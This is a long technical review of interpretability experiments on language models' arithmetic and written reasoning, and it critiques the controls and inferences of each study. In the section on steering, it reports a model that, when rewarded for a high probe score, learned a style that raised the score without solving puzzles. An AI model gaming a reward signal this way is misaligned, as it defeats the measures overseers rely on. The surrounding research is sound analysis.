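| Larger operand, smaller operand and their difference | 252 | 108 |
| Running sums (a column's total, including any incoming carry) | 180 | 49 |
| Column sums (without the incoming carry) | 151 | 30 |
| Operands | 124 | 25 |
| Digits of the operands | 298 | 33 |
| Partial products, such as 3 × 7 | 98 | 5 |
| The sum in addition | 10 | 3 |
| Digits of the answer | 129 | 0 |
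| Carries | 88 | 0 |

For some of the answer digits and carries, the test could hardly have given any result but zero. An answer ends in 1 when the units product is 1, 21 or 81, so the average state for such answers is a weighted average of the average states for those three products. Deleting the directions that separate the products therefore removes nearly everything that separates the last digits. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the last digit to inherit the units product's result. The same argument applies to the units carry in multiplication, which the units product also determines.

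The test could reach this verdict even if the model stored the carry separately. Suppose a layer holds the units digits of an addition and a carry on its own axis w:

h = a·u + b·v + carry·w.

When the total of the units digits goes from 8 to 9, the average state moves by 0.5u + 0.5v. From 9 to 10, it moves by 0.5u + 0.5v + w. The difference between these two steps is w, the carry's own axis, so the probe subspace for the total contains w. Because the total is on the carry's list of related quantities, the test deletes w, and the test's result is that the carry inherited its shape.

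Kumar and colleagues warn that the deletion can remove directions that belong to the quantity itself. This certainly happens for three of the 26 quantities with lists in multiplication, because their lists contain the same quantity under another name. For example, the units column of 23 × 17 contains only the product 21, so its column sum is also 21. The list for that column sum consists of the units product, so deleting it removes the quantity the test was supposed to examine.

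A list can also be too short, which produces false "owned" verdicts. The difference between two numbers is odd exactly when their sum is odd. A model that stores whether the sum is odd will therefore show a pattern that alternates with the difference, even if it never computes the difference. The list for the difference contains only the two operands, and deleting these separately may not remove the pattern. This could explain some of the owned shapes in the first row of the table.

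A shape counts as inherited if its evidence falls at all when the related quantities are removed, even if what remains would still pass the shape test. The 81% figure therefore depends on the lists and on this strict rule, and it doesn't mean that 81% of probe findings are false.

### Damage says little about ownership

Deleting the probe subspace lowered accuracy by an average of 12.6 percentage points across the 1,330 cases. Deleting only the shape's directions, at most five of them, lowered it by 7.7 points, or 61% as much. The effect varied greatly between layers. For the six main quantities in GPT-J's additions, deleting the probe subspace lowered accuracy by an average of 53 points at layer 14 but only 2 points at layer 4.

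Kumar and colleagues count a shape as causal if deleting its directions changes the correct answer's logit by at least 0.5 more than deleting random subspaces does. They found that 41% of owned shapes and 42% of inherited ones were causal. A large effect therefore doesn't indicate that a direction belongs to the probed quantity. If deleting the directions for the last digit of 391 makes the model fail, the model may have needed the 21 instead. However, the two percentages would also be similar if the ownership test's results were mostly noise, so this conclusion depends on that test being reliable.

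Only 46 cases passed all four tests. One was the sum of the tens digits (4 + 3 = 7 for 47 + 38) in GPT-J at layer 20 of 28. Deleting the probe subspace for this sum lowered accuracy by 56.6 points. When Kumar and colleagues deleted the subspaces of the two tens digits instead, the evidence for the sum's ribbon nearly doubled, so they conclude that the model has a code for the sum that the digits don't explain.

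But its list of related quantities contains only those two digits. The tens digit of the answer is either the last digit of the column sum or one more, depending on the carry. The model may already have computed the answer by layer 20, and the ribbon could represent that answer.

The interventions changed only the "=" token, so they can't show what the model does with the digits at earlier tokens. The random subspaces were a weak control because they matched the probe subspace in number of directions but not in variance. Kumar and colleagues corrected the logit changes for the effect of random deletions but did not correct the losses of accuracy. They tested only problems the model had answered correctly, so almost any disturbance could lower accuracy.

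### Problems that separate related quantities

Leaving out wrong answers also discards useful evidence. When a model adds correctly, the true carry and the carry it used are normally the same. *The Shape of Addition* uses mistakes to tell them apart. The study infers that the model lost a carry if it writes a digit that is 1 too low, and that it added a carry that wasn't there if the digit is 1 too high. This assumes that the model otherwise adds the column correctly. On these problems, a direction that the model uses for the carry should follow the inferred carry rather than the true one.

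Balancing the problems doesn't remove the correlation between the carry and the digits. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) trained carry probes on equal numbers of sums with and without a carry, and their accuracy was close to 100% by layer 19. Guessing would be right only half the time on such a set, but if the digit pairs within each half are random, predicting a carry whenever the first number's units digit is 5 or more is right 75% of the time.

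Statistical controls can partly help with this. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes conditional probing, in which the probe receives a related quantity along with the hidden state. If the probe receives both units digits and is flexible enough, it can compute the carry from them, so the hidden state can't add anything. The paper's own method instead predicts the hidden state from the quantities. For a sum, researchers could check whether adding the carry to the digits improves a linear prediction of the hidden state. It would not in the layer that contains only the two copied digits. The paper acknowledges that this method is still observational and can't show what the model uses.

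Longer sums offer a better way to separate a carry from nearby digits. No column produces a carry in 5552 + 4447 = 9999, but changing one digit to give 5553 + 4447 = 10000 makes every column produce one. The thousands column adds 5 and 4 in both sums, so a probe can't tell from those digits alone whether that column produces a carry. Dalton's problems include long chains of carries like this one, as well as sums whose digits suggest carries but which contain no long chain. A probe that only responds to large digits should do badly on the second kind.

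Patching needs equally careful matching. In *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that look inside language models, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) searched Llama 3.1 8B for a representation of the carry in addition problems. They matched some pairs of problems on everything they could except the carry, such as 17 + 75 = 92 and 11 + 71 = 82. The operands have the same tens digits in both problems, and both answers end in 2. Patching the carry from the second problem into the first should therefore change the answer from 92 to 82.

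With such pairs, patching appeared to find a carry at the last token in the model's middle layers, but it failed completely with randomly chosen pairs. Mueller and colleagues think the patches probably moved the tens digit of the answer, since copying the 8 from 82 also turns 92 into 82. They suggest that the model may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form their methods can't find.

The donor 47 + 32, which has the same tens digits as 47 + 38, has the same weakness. A donor with different tens digits, such as 21 + 42, gives a different result for each quantity that the patch might have copied:

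| What the patch copies into 47 + 38 | Answer with donor 47 + 32 = 79 | Answer with donor 21 + 42 = 63 |
|---|---|---|
| The carry | 75 | 75 |
| The tens digit of the answer | 75 | 65 |
| The total of the units digits | 79 | 73 |
| The whole answer | 79 | 63 |

*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) uses a similar design to test whether the parts of a model that produce the units digit also supply the carry. It patches those parts from 347 + 415 = 762 into 347 + 231 = 578. The answer should become 572 if they supply only the units digit, and 582 if they also supply the carry.

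Some quantities can't be separated using small numbers. When two numbers below 100 are added, the hundreds digit of the answer always equals the carry out of the tens column. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) therefore tested very small transformers on sums whose hundreds digit was not just a carry. The models got fewer than 1% right, and on average they assigned a much higher logit to the digit that would mark a carry than to the correct digit. They had apparently learned to treat the hundreds position as a sign that a carry had arrived.

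Even a patch that changes the answer exactly as a carry should isn't conclusive. *Parasite Features* (2026) re-examines the benchmark's addition task and classifies its carry feature as working through a spurious pathway, similar to the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues described. The paper also finds such features for a deliberately nonsensical grammar task, which has no sensible algorithm they could be part of.

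Deletion experiments can use the same kind of matching. If a direction holds only the carry, setting it to its "no carry" value should change the answer to 47 + 38 from 85 to 75 and leave the answer to 42 + 35 at 77. If it holds the total of the units digits, setting it to any fixed value should change the last digit of at least one answer, because the totals are 15 and 7 and no single value gives the right last digit for both.

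## What has ablation shown in written, multi-step reasoning?

Some models get many more answers wrong when they write out a solution after a probed direction is deleted, but this hasn't shown that they were using what the probe was trained to find. In the largest effect, a chat model solving school mathematics problems lost a third of its right answers after researchers deleted directions that partly encode how the steps of a solution depend on one another. For directions that indicate whether an answer is correct, most of the evidence comes from steering, which adds a direction to the hidden state instead of deleting it.

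### Rereading and compounding errors

A model that writes out its steps can store intermediate results in its text. For 47 + 38 it might write "7 + 8 = 15, write 5, carry 1. 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. The answer is 85." Each written token goes back into the model as input, starting at the first layer. If researchers delete the carry from every hidden state at layer 10, the first nine layers can still read the "1" after the word "carry". The model may therefore lose its internal carry and still write 85.

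Small chances of error at each token also add up over a long solution, as with Singh's bracket strings, but a model sometimes corrects its own mistakes. The damage to individual tokens therefore doesn't determine the damage to the final answer.

One of the two main ways to run the test is regeneration, in which the model writes a new solution while the deletion is active and researchers score the new answer. This measures the total effect on the model's behaviour, including errors that grow and errors that the model repairs. It needs a random control, because a tiny change can switch the model's choice between two almost equally likely words, and the rest of the solution may then differ. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, deleting a random direction changed the wording of most responses.

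The alternative, called teacher forcing or forced decoding, is to hold the original text fixed. Researchers feed the model its original solution, apply the deletion and measure how the probability of each original token changes. This shows which tokens the deletion affects, since every step starts from the same text. But it can hide the importance of an early step. Once the text contains "4 + 3 + 1 = 8. The answer is", the model no longer needs an internal carry, so a deletion at that point should do little even if the model used the carry to write the earlier steps.

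Combining the two methods would separate the effect that passes through the text from the effect that doesn't:

| Solution text | Deletion while the model gives its final answer | What a drop in accuracy measures |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Active | The effect that bypasses the text |
| Written during the deletion | Switched off | The effect that passes through the text |
| Written during the deletion | Active | Both together |

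### When each value becomes readable

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, used fixed text to find out when models work out their answers. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the usual name for written reasoning.) They gave models problems such as

A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?

Three solved examples showed the models how to write out the solution:

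A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, B = 5, A = 1 + B, A = 1 + 5, A = 6.

The models solved nearly all of these problems. Kudo and colleagues trained a separate probe for every token, layer and variable. Before Qwen2.5-7B began to write, no probe exceeded 50.5% accuracy for B or 17.9% for A. Once it was writing, the best probes were 100% accurate for B and at least 97% accurate for A. Their accuracy rose a few tokens before each value appeared in the text.

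A linear probe can add two copied digits by itself, so the 50.5% for B doesn't show that the model had already worked out half of the values. Because the problems mixed additions and subtractions, a probe that always added would be right on the additions. Results on problems with an irrelevant third equation, such as C = 4 + 5, also suggest that the probes did the arithmetic. Before the model began to write, probes read C with 43.7% accuracy, almost as well as B (47.7%), although the model needed only B.

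To test causation, Kudo and colleagues took hidden states from a problem with the same format but different numbers and patched them into the original run in blocks, each covering one equation and four layers. They kept the preceding text fixed and let the model produce only the next value. Patching some of the written steps made the model give the other problem's answer, while patching the problem statement had almost no effect.

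The steps that mattered were always recent. The final answer depended on the equation the model was completing and the last equation that stated a value it needed. Patching "B = 2 + 3" in the written solution changed the intermediate result B = 5, but patching the same equation in the problem did not. This last finding was strongest in the Qwen models other than Qwen2.5-Math-7B. That model and other families depended weakly on the problem statement.

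Kudo and colleagues conclude that the written steps faithfully reflect how the model reaches its answer. Their evidence does count against one kind of unfaithfulness, in which the model works out the answer while reading the problem, writes steps that don't affect it, and then retrieves the stored answer. If the model did this, patching the problem statement should have changed the final answer.

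But the fixed text made a null result for the problem statement likely. Once the model has written "A = 1 + 5, A =", it doesn't need the problem statement to fill in the next number. It must have used the problem to write those steps, and if it had regenerated them after the patch, the answer might well have changed. Kudo and colleagues deliberately leave aside how the problem affects the written steps. An ablation that deletes B at the tokens of the problem could likewise leave the final answer unchanged just because the text already contains a 5.

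Each patch also replaced whole hidden states, so it moved everything the states contained and not only the values that the probes had read.

### Depth and distance in a tree

In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) deleted probe directions while models regenerated their solutions. The paper's main task uses small trees of up to seven numbered points, where each point branches into two below it. The model must write the shortest path from one point to another, sometimes through a third. A point's depth is the number of links between it and the top, and the distance between two points is the number of links on the path joining them.

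Dawes and colleagues trained two probes on the hidden states at the points' numbers in the model's final answer. They trained the distance probe to find five directions in which the straight-line distance between two states matches the distance between their points in the tree, and the depth probe to find one direction along which the states are ordered by depth. They then set the hidden states' components along all six directions to zero at one layer, at every token, and had the model write its response again.

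The best model on this task, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained to reason at length, found the exact path 88.5% of the time. Deleting the six directions lowered its accuracy about as much as deleting the six main directions of variation (the top principal components) of its written reasoning. Deleting the six main directions at the points' own tokens lowered accuracy slightly more.

The comparison with principal components matters because the probes could use only ten directions, chosen because they carry most of the variance (about 90% in most layers). Six random directions from those ten would carry about 54% of the variance on average, while six from the model's full 5,120-dimensional hidden state would carry about 0.1%. Dawes and colleagues also used a random control drawn from the full hidden state, but it is far weaker than Jiang's, which matched the variance. Removing the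 probe directions did no special damage compared with removing other high-variance directions. The experiment shows that the model needs these directions, but not that it needs them for depth and distance.

When Dawes and colleagues let the probes use up to 50 principal components instead of 10, the probes' correlations with the true values improved substantially, but deleting the subspaces they found changed the logits much less. The researchers suggest that the larger subspaces mix useful structure with noise. The added components also carry little variance, so when a probe relies on them, there is little to delete along the directions it finds.

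In the fixed-text version of the test, Dawes and colleagues kept the original answer and measured the average size of the change in the logits. Deleting the six probe directions changed the logits more than deleting the entire hidden state did, even though deleting the entire state reduced accuracy on regenerated answers to zero. The size of the change in logits is therefore an unreliable measure of damage here.

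### Depth and distance in school mathematics

Dawes and colleagues then turned to GSM8K, a widely used set of school word problems. Written solutions have no tree that gives the true depths, so they asked another language model to judge which earlier steps each step directly depended on, and built a network of steps for each solution from its answers. They averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each step and trained the same two kinds of probe on 400 solutions from the reasoning model and 400 from an older chat model of the same size.

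The correlations were weak. On correctly answered problems, the best distance probe had a correlation of 0.29 with the judged distance in the reasoning model and 0.26 in the chat model, accounting for less than a tenth of the variation. The best depth probes reached 0.49 and 0.52 respectively, or about a quarter of the variation. Depth was not clearly easier to read in the tree task, where the correlation for the same reasoning model was 0.37, although that figure includes problems the model got wrong. The tree task's main advantage is that its true depths are known.

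The depth probe may also have simply learned to detect how much the model has already written. This would work when each step builds on the one before, because a step's depth is then just its place in the solution. The chat model's solutions were shorter and more often had this structure, and its depth probe did slightly better. To rule out this explanation, researchers could compare steps that come equally late in a solution but differ in depth.

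Dawes and colleagues ran the deletions only on problems that each model had first answered correctly, so the accuracy could only fall. The percentages they report correspond to the following numbers of lost answers:

| Deleted directions | Reasoning model (364 problems) | Chat model (305 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.75% (10 answers) | 6.23% (19) |
| Depth | 3.02% (11) | 18.36% (56) |
| Distance | 5.49% (20) | 33.77% (103) |
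| Depth and distance | 4.40% (16) | 39.02% (119) |

For the reasoning model, the evidence is ten more lost answers than in the random control. If no problem failed under both deletions, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 about one time in ten. The evidence would be much stronger if the same ten problems failed under both. Deleting depth and distance together also led to fewer lost answers than deleting distance alone, which suggests that differences of a few answers mean little.

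The chat model's losses are far too large to be chance, but they may come from removing a lot of variance, as in the tree task. The random control matched the probe directions only in number, not in variance, and deleting the main directions of variation did more damage than deleting the probe directions.

The distance probes did about equally well in the two models, but when distance was deleted, the chat model lost six times as large a share of its right answers as the reasoning model did. Dawes and colleagues suggest that the chat model's calculation is more fragile, since it was less accurate to begin with (76.4%, compared with 91.0%) and random deletions harmed it more. They don't conclude that it represents the structure of its solutions more strongly. Another possible explanation is that the reasoning model corrects some of its errors as it writes. Fixed-text results for the same problems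 could help to test this by showing whether the deletion disturbs individual steps equally in both models.

Scoring only the problems a model first answered correctly can hide gains on the others, as a third set of problems shows. These came from HiBench, a collection of tasks about hierarchies, and involved finding the common ancestor of two points in a tree. The reasoning model got 33 of 82 right. After deletion of the probe directions, it got only 17 of those 33 right, but it also got 16 of the other problems right, so its overall accuracy did not change. A score based only on the 33 problems it originally got right would have shown a loss of almost half. Deleting random directions affected the answers less, preserving 24 right answers and adding 11.

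### Deleting correctness

Probes can often predict whether a model's answer is right. A model needs the carry, or something equivalent, to add 47 and 38, but it doesn't need a signal that its answer will be right, and such a signal wouldn't determine which number to write. The model could use the signal to decide whether to check its work, go back a step or stop, so an experiment that deletes the signal should measure these decisions as well as the final answers.

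Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, measured only whether the answers changed. They trained a probe to predict one model's correctness and applied it to another to test whether different models encode correctness in the same way. Across pairs of models, the probe was right 66% of the time, only about three points better than the 62.9% achieved by always guessing the more common outcome.

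They then deleted the probe's subspace, which changed only 1.5% of answers on problems that all 14 models had solved. They conclude that the models encode correctness without using it, and call this encoding "epiphenomenal".

There is very little evidence for this. Only five problems met the condition, which gives 70 answers across the 14 models, so 1.5% is about one changed answer. When Usama and Chang included all 224 problems that at least ten models had solved, the rate rose to 5.5%, ranging from 3% to 7% across models. Both sets contain mainly easy problems, which give a model little reason to change its answer.

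The result is even weaker evidence about mathematics. Only 200 of the 800 problems in the full set came from GSM8K, and the others tested science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The reported rates combine all four. The procedure also has no refit check, so a new probe might still have predicted correctness after the deletion.

Usama and Chang also switched off individual attention heads. Switching off the most influential head changed between 20% and 63% of 30 correct answers, depending on the model. They acknowledge that this reflects the heads' general importance rather than a specific role in representing correctness.

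### Steering towards correct answers

If a model uses a correctness direction, pushing the hidden state along it might improve the answers. In a student project report for a Stanford course, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) tried this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines a few numbers to reach a target. They trained a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 by rewarding it for correct solutions. At the end of the model's written reasoning, a probe could then predict with an AUROC of 0.98 whether its answer would be right.

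Researchers added the probe direction to the hidden state partway through a solution and let the model continue. Without the added direction, the model's accuracy on 97 partly written solutions was 57.7%.

| Strength of the push | Accuracy with the probe direction | Accuracy with a random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56.7% | 63.9% |
| 1 | 59.8% | 57.7% |
| 2 | 51.5% | 54.6% |

The probe direction did no better than a random one, but with 97 solutions, each accuracy has a standard error of about five points, so the test would have missed a modest benefit. The push also came too late to help much, because the model had already written its reasoning and could copy the equation from it if it had found one. Because the experiment deleted nothing, it doesn't test whether the model needs the direction.

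Yeung and Ramaswamy then trained the model further by rewarding it for a high probe score. Its accuracy fell by 25 points because it learned to write in a style that raised the score without solving the puzzles. When they repeated the steering experiment, the probe direction beat the random one by eight points at one strength, while steering along another direction that correlated with correctness didn't help. They conclude that training made the probe direction "partly causal". This is plausible, but the eight-point lead is barely larger than the random direction's seven-point lead in the first experiment.

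Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, ran a much larger search on a similar puzzle. They trained a model with only three million parameters to write out each step, including when it gives up on an approach and goes back. In one puzzle, the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 have to make 425. One of the solutions the model learned from starts with 6 × 75 = 450, goes back, then tries 10 × 50 = 500 and subtracts 75 to get 425.

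In this set-up, a step is correct exactly when the target can still be reached after it. Nwadike and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each step was correct and whether the final answer would be right. The final-answer probes were better than chance early in a solution and reached an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end.

They then looked for a direction that would improve the solutions. They tried the probe's weights, the difference between the class means, and a vector trained to make a correct final answer more likely. They also varied the layer, the token, the part of the network and the strength of the push. None of these choices consistently improved the solutions. In one set of tests on attention heads, with 256 puzzles each, the largest gain was five corrected answers, but the same intervention made three or four correct answers wrong, depending on the method. Pushing along the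 probe direction in all 22 heads corrected three answers and made seven correct ones wrong.

Whether the text is fixed matters because a direction can make a known answer more likely without helping the model find it. Nwadike and colleagues trained the vector to raise the probability of a given correct answer, but it didn't reliably lead to a correct answer when the model wrote a new solution.

The steering still changed the length of solutions, how often the model backtracked and whether its final expression made sense, but these changes did not form a pattern associated with better reasoning. The most direct follow-up test of whether the model uses the direction that indicates whether the target is within reach would be to delete that direction and count how often the model still backtracks from dead ends. If it backtracked less often from dead ends but no less often from other positions,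 that would be good evidence that it uses the signal, even if its final accuracy hardly changed.

### A direction for each question

Steering with a direction built for a single question works much better. For each question, Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the states from the model's written reasoning that had produced the right answer in their transplant experiment, and subtracted half the average of those that had not. They then rotated the last hidden state of the prompt towards this direction before the model wrote anything.

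Across 25 tasks, including GSM8K, this raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% when the model wrote out its reasoning. Rotating towards the average of the unsuccessful states reduced accuracy to 9%. Averaging the directions over all questions in a task and using the result for every question left accuracy at 46%.

The contrast supports the idea that a general signal of correctness can't supply an answer. A direction built from one question's successful states can contain information about that question, perhaps including the answer. Mehrafarin and Konstas needed the correct answers to decide which states were successful, so the 85% isn't a fair measure of what the model could do unaided. The model wrote short intermediate steps on some questions, which suggests that the directions didn't always simply supply the final answer. The experiment provides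 evidence of sufficiency, but it doesn't show that the written reasoning depends on these states.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tests removing the direction of one particular answer, which it takes from the output layer's weights for that answer's token instead of training a probe. The direction was removed at the last token of the input, and the models then wrote a new response of up to 256 tokens. In a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, this changed whether the answer was correct on 55% of the questions from ProsQA, a set of logic questions about connections in a graph. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the figure was between 25% and 38%, depending on the layer.

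These figures overstate the effect of deletion. The experiment tried strengths of 1, 3, 5 and 10, and the figures come from the one that changed the answer's probability most. If these strengths work like α in Singh's partial deletions, a strength of 1 deletes the component, 3 reverses it and doubles its size, and 10 reverses it and makes it nine times as large. The higher strengths would therefore push the model away from the answer. The rate also includes answers that changed from wrong to right. Since ProsQA contains no calculations, the result is only weak evidence about mathematical reasoning.

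### Reasoning in hidden states instead of text

Some models replace the written steps with hidden states, often called latent thoughts. After reading the problem, such a model feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input, repeats this a few times and then writes the answer. It has no written steps to reread, but errors can still compound, because a change to one thought affects all the later ones.

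Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, studied two designs of this kind, both built on the small language model GPT-2. Coconut learns by replacing its written steps with latent thoughts a few at a time, while CODI learns to compress a written solution into latent thoughts. For comparison, the researchers trained a "pause" model like Coconut but with fixed, learned tokens in place of the thoughts, so no hidden state returned to the model as input. They also trained a version of Coconut that kept returning to other stages of its training. They then removed all the thoughts and tested the models on GSM8K.

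| Model | Accuracy with thoughts | Accuracy without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause model | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut with mixed training | 30.8% | 39.1% |

Coconut appears to depend heavily on its thoughts, but some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar format of answering without them, because by the end of training it always had thoughts before the answer. The version with mixed training did better without thoughts. It may have gone back to writing out its steps, since its training continued to include other stages and its 39.1% is close to the 41.9% of a GPT-2 model trained to reason in writing.

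The removal also shows that a readable pattern in a model's thoughts is weak evidence that the model uses it. Earlier work had applied the output layer to CODI's thoughts, found intermediate results of the calculation, and taken this as a sign that the model uses the thoughts as a scratchpad. Aswal and colleagues found such results even more often in the pause model, but it lost only 5 points when they removed its thoughts, compared with 16 for CODI.

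Aswal and colleagues also tried deleting only part of each thought. They measured how strongly the loss responded to small changes in the thought and selected the directions that accounted for 95% of this sensitivity. Deleting these directions lowered every model's accuracy on GSM8K, while deleting equally many random directions had almost no effect. As with Fadnavis and colleagues' trained subspace, the method selects directions for their effect on the output, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show what those directions represent, as Aswal and colleagues acknowledge.

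On ProsQA, deleting the same kind of directions left accuracy intact. Multiplying them by large factors, up to 100, changed more answers in Coconut and the pause model than multiplying random directions did. Aswal and colleagues take this as a sign that the thoughts have a weak influence even when the model can do without them. But an effect that appears only when the directions are scaled far beyond their normal size doesn't show that the model relies on them in ordinary use.

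Patching gives better evidence for arithmetic. Aswal and colleagues ran each model on one problem and patched in hidden states from another to see which states would bring back the other problem's output. In CODI and both versions of Coconut, patching in all the thoughts together worked better than patching in any part of the prompt, while patching in a single thought had little effect. In the Coconut version with mixed training, the thoughts strongly influence the answers, even though the model gets more answers right without them. An experiment that only removed the thoughts and looked for a drop in accuracy would have missed this influence.
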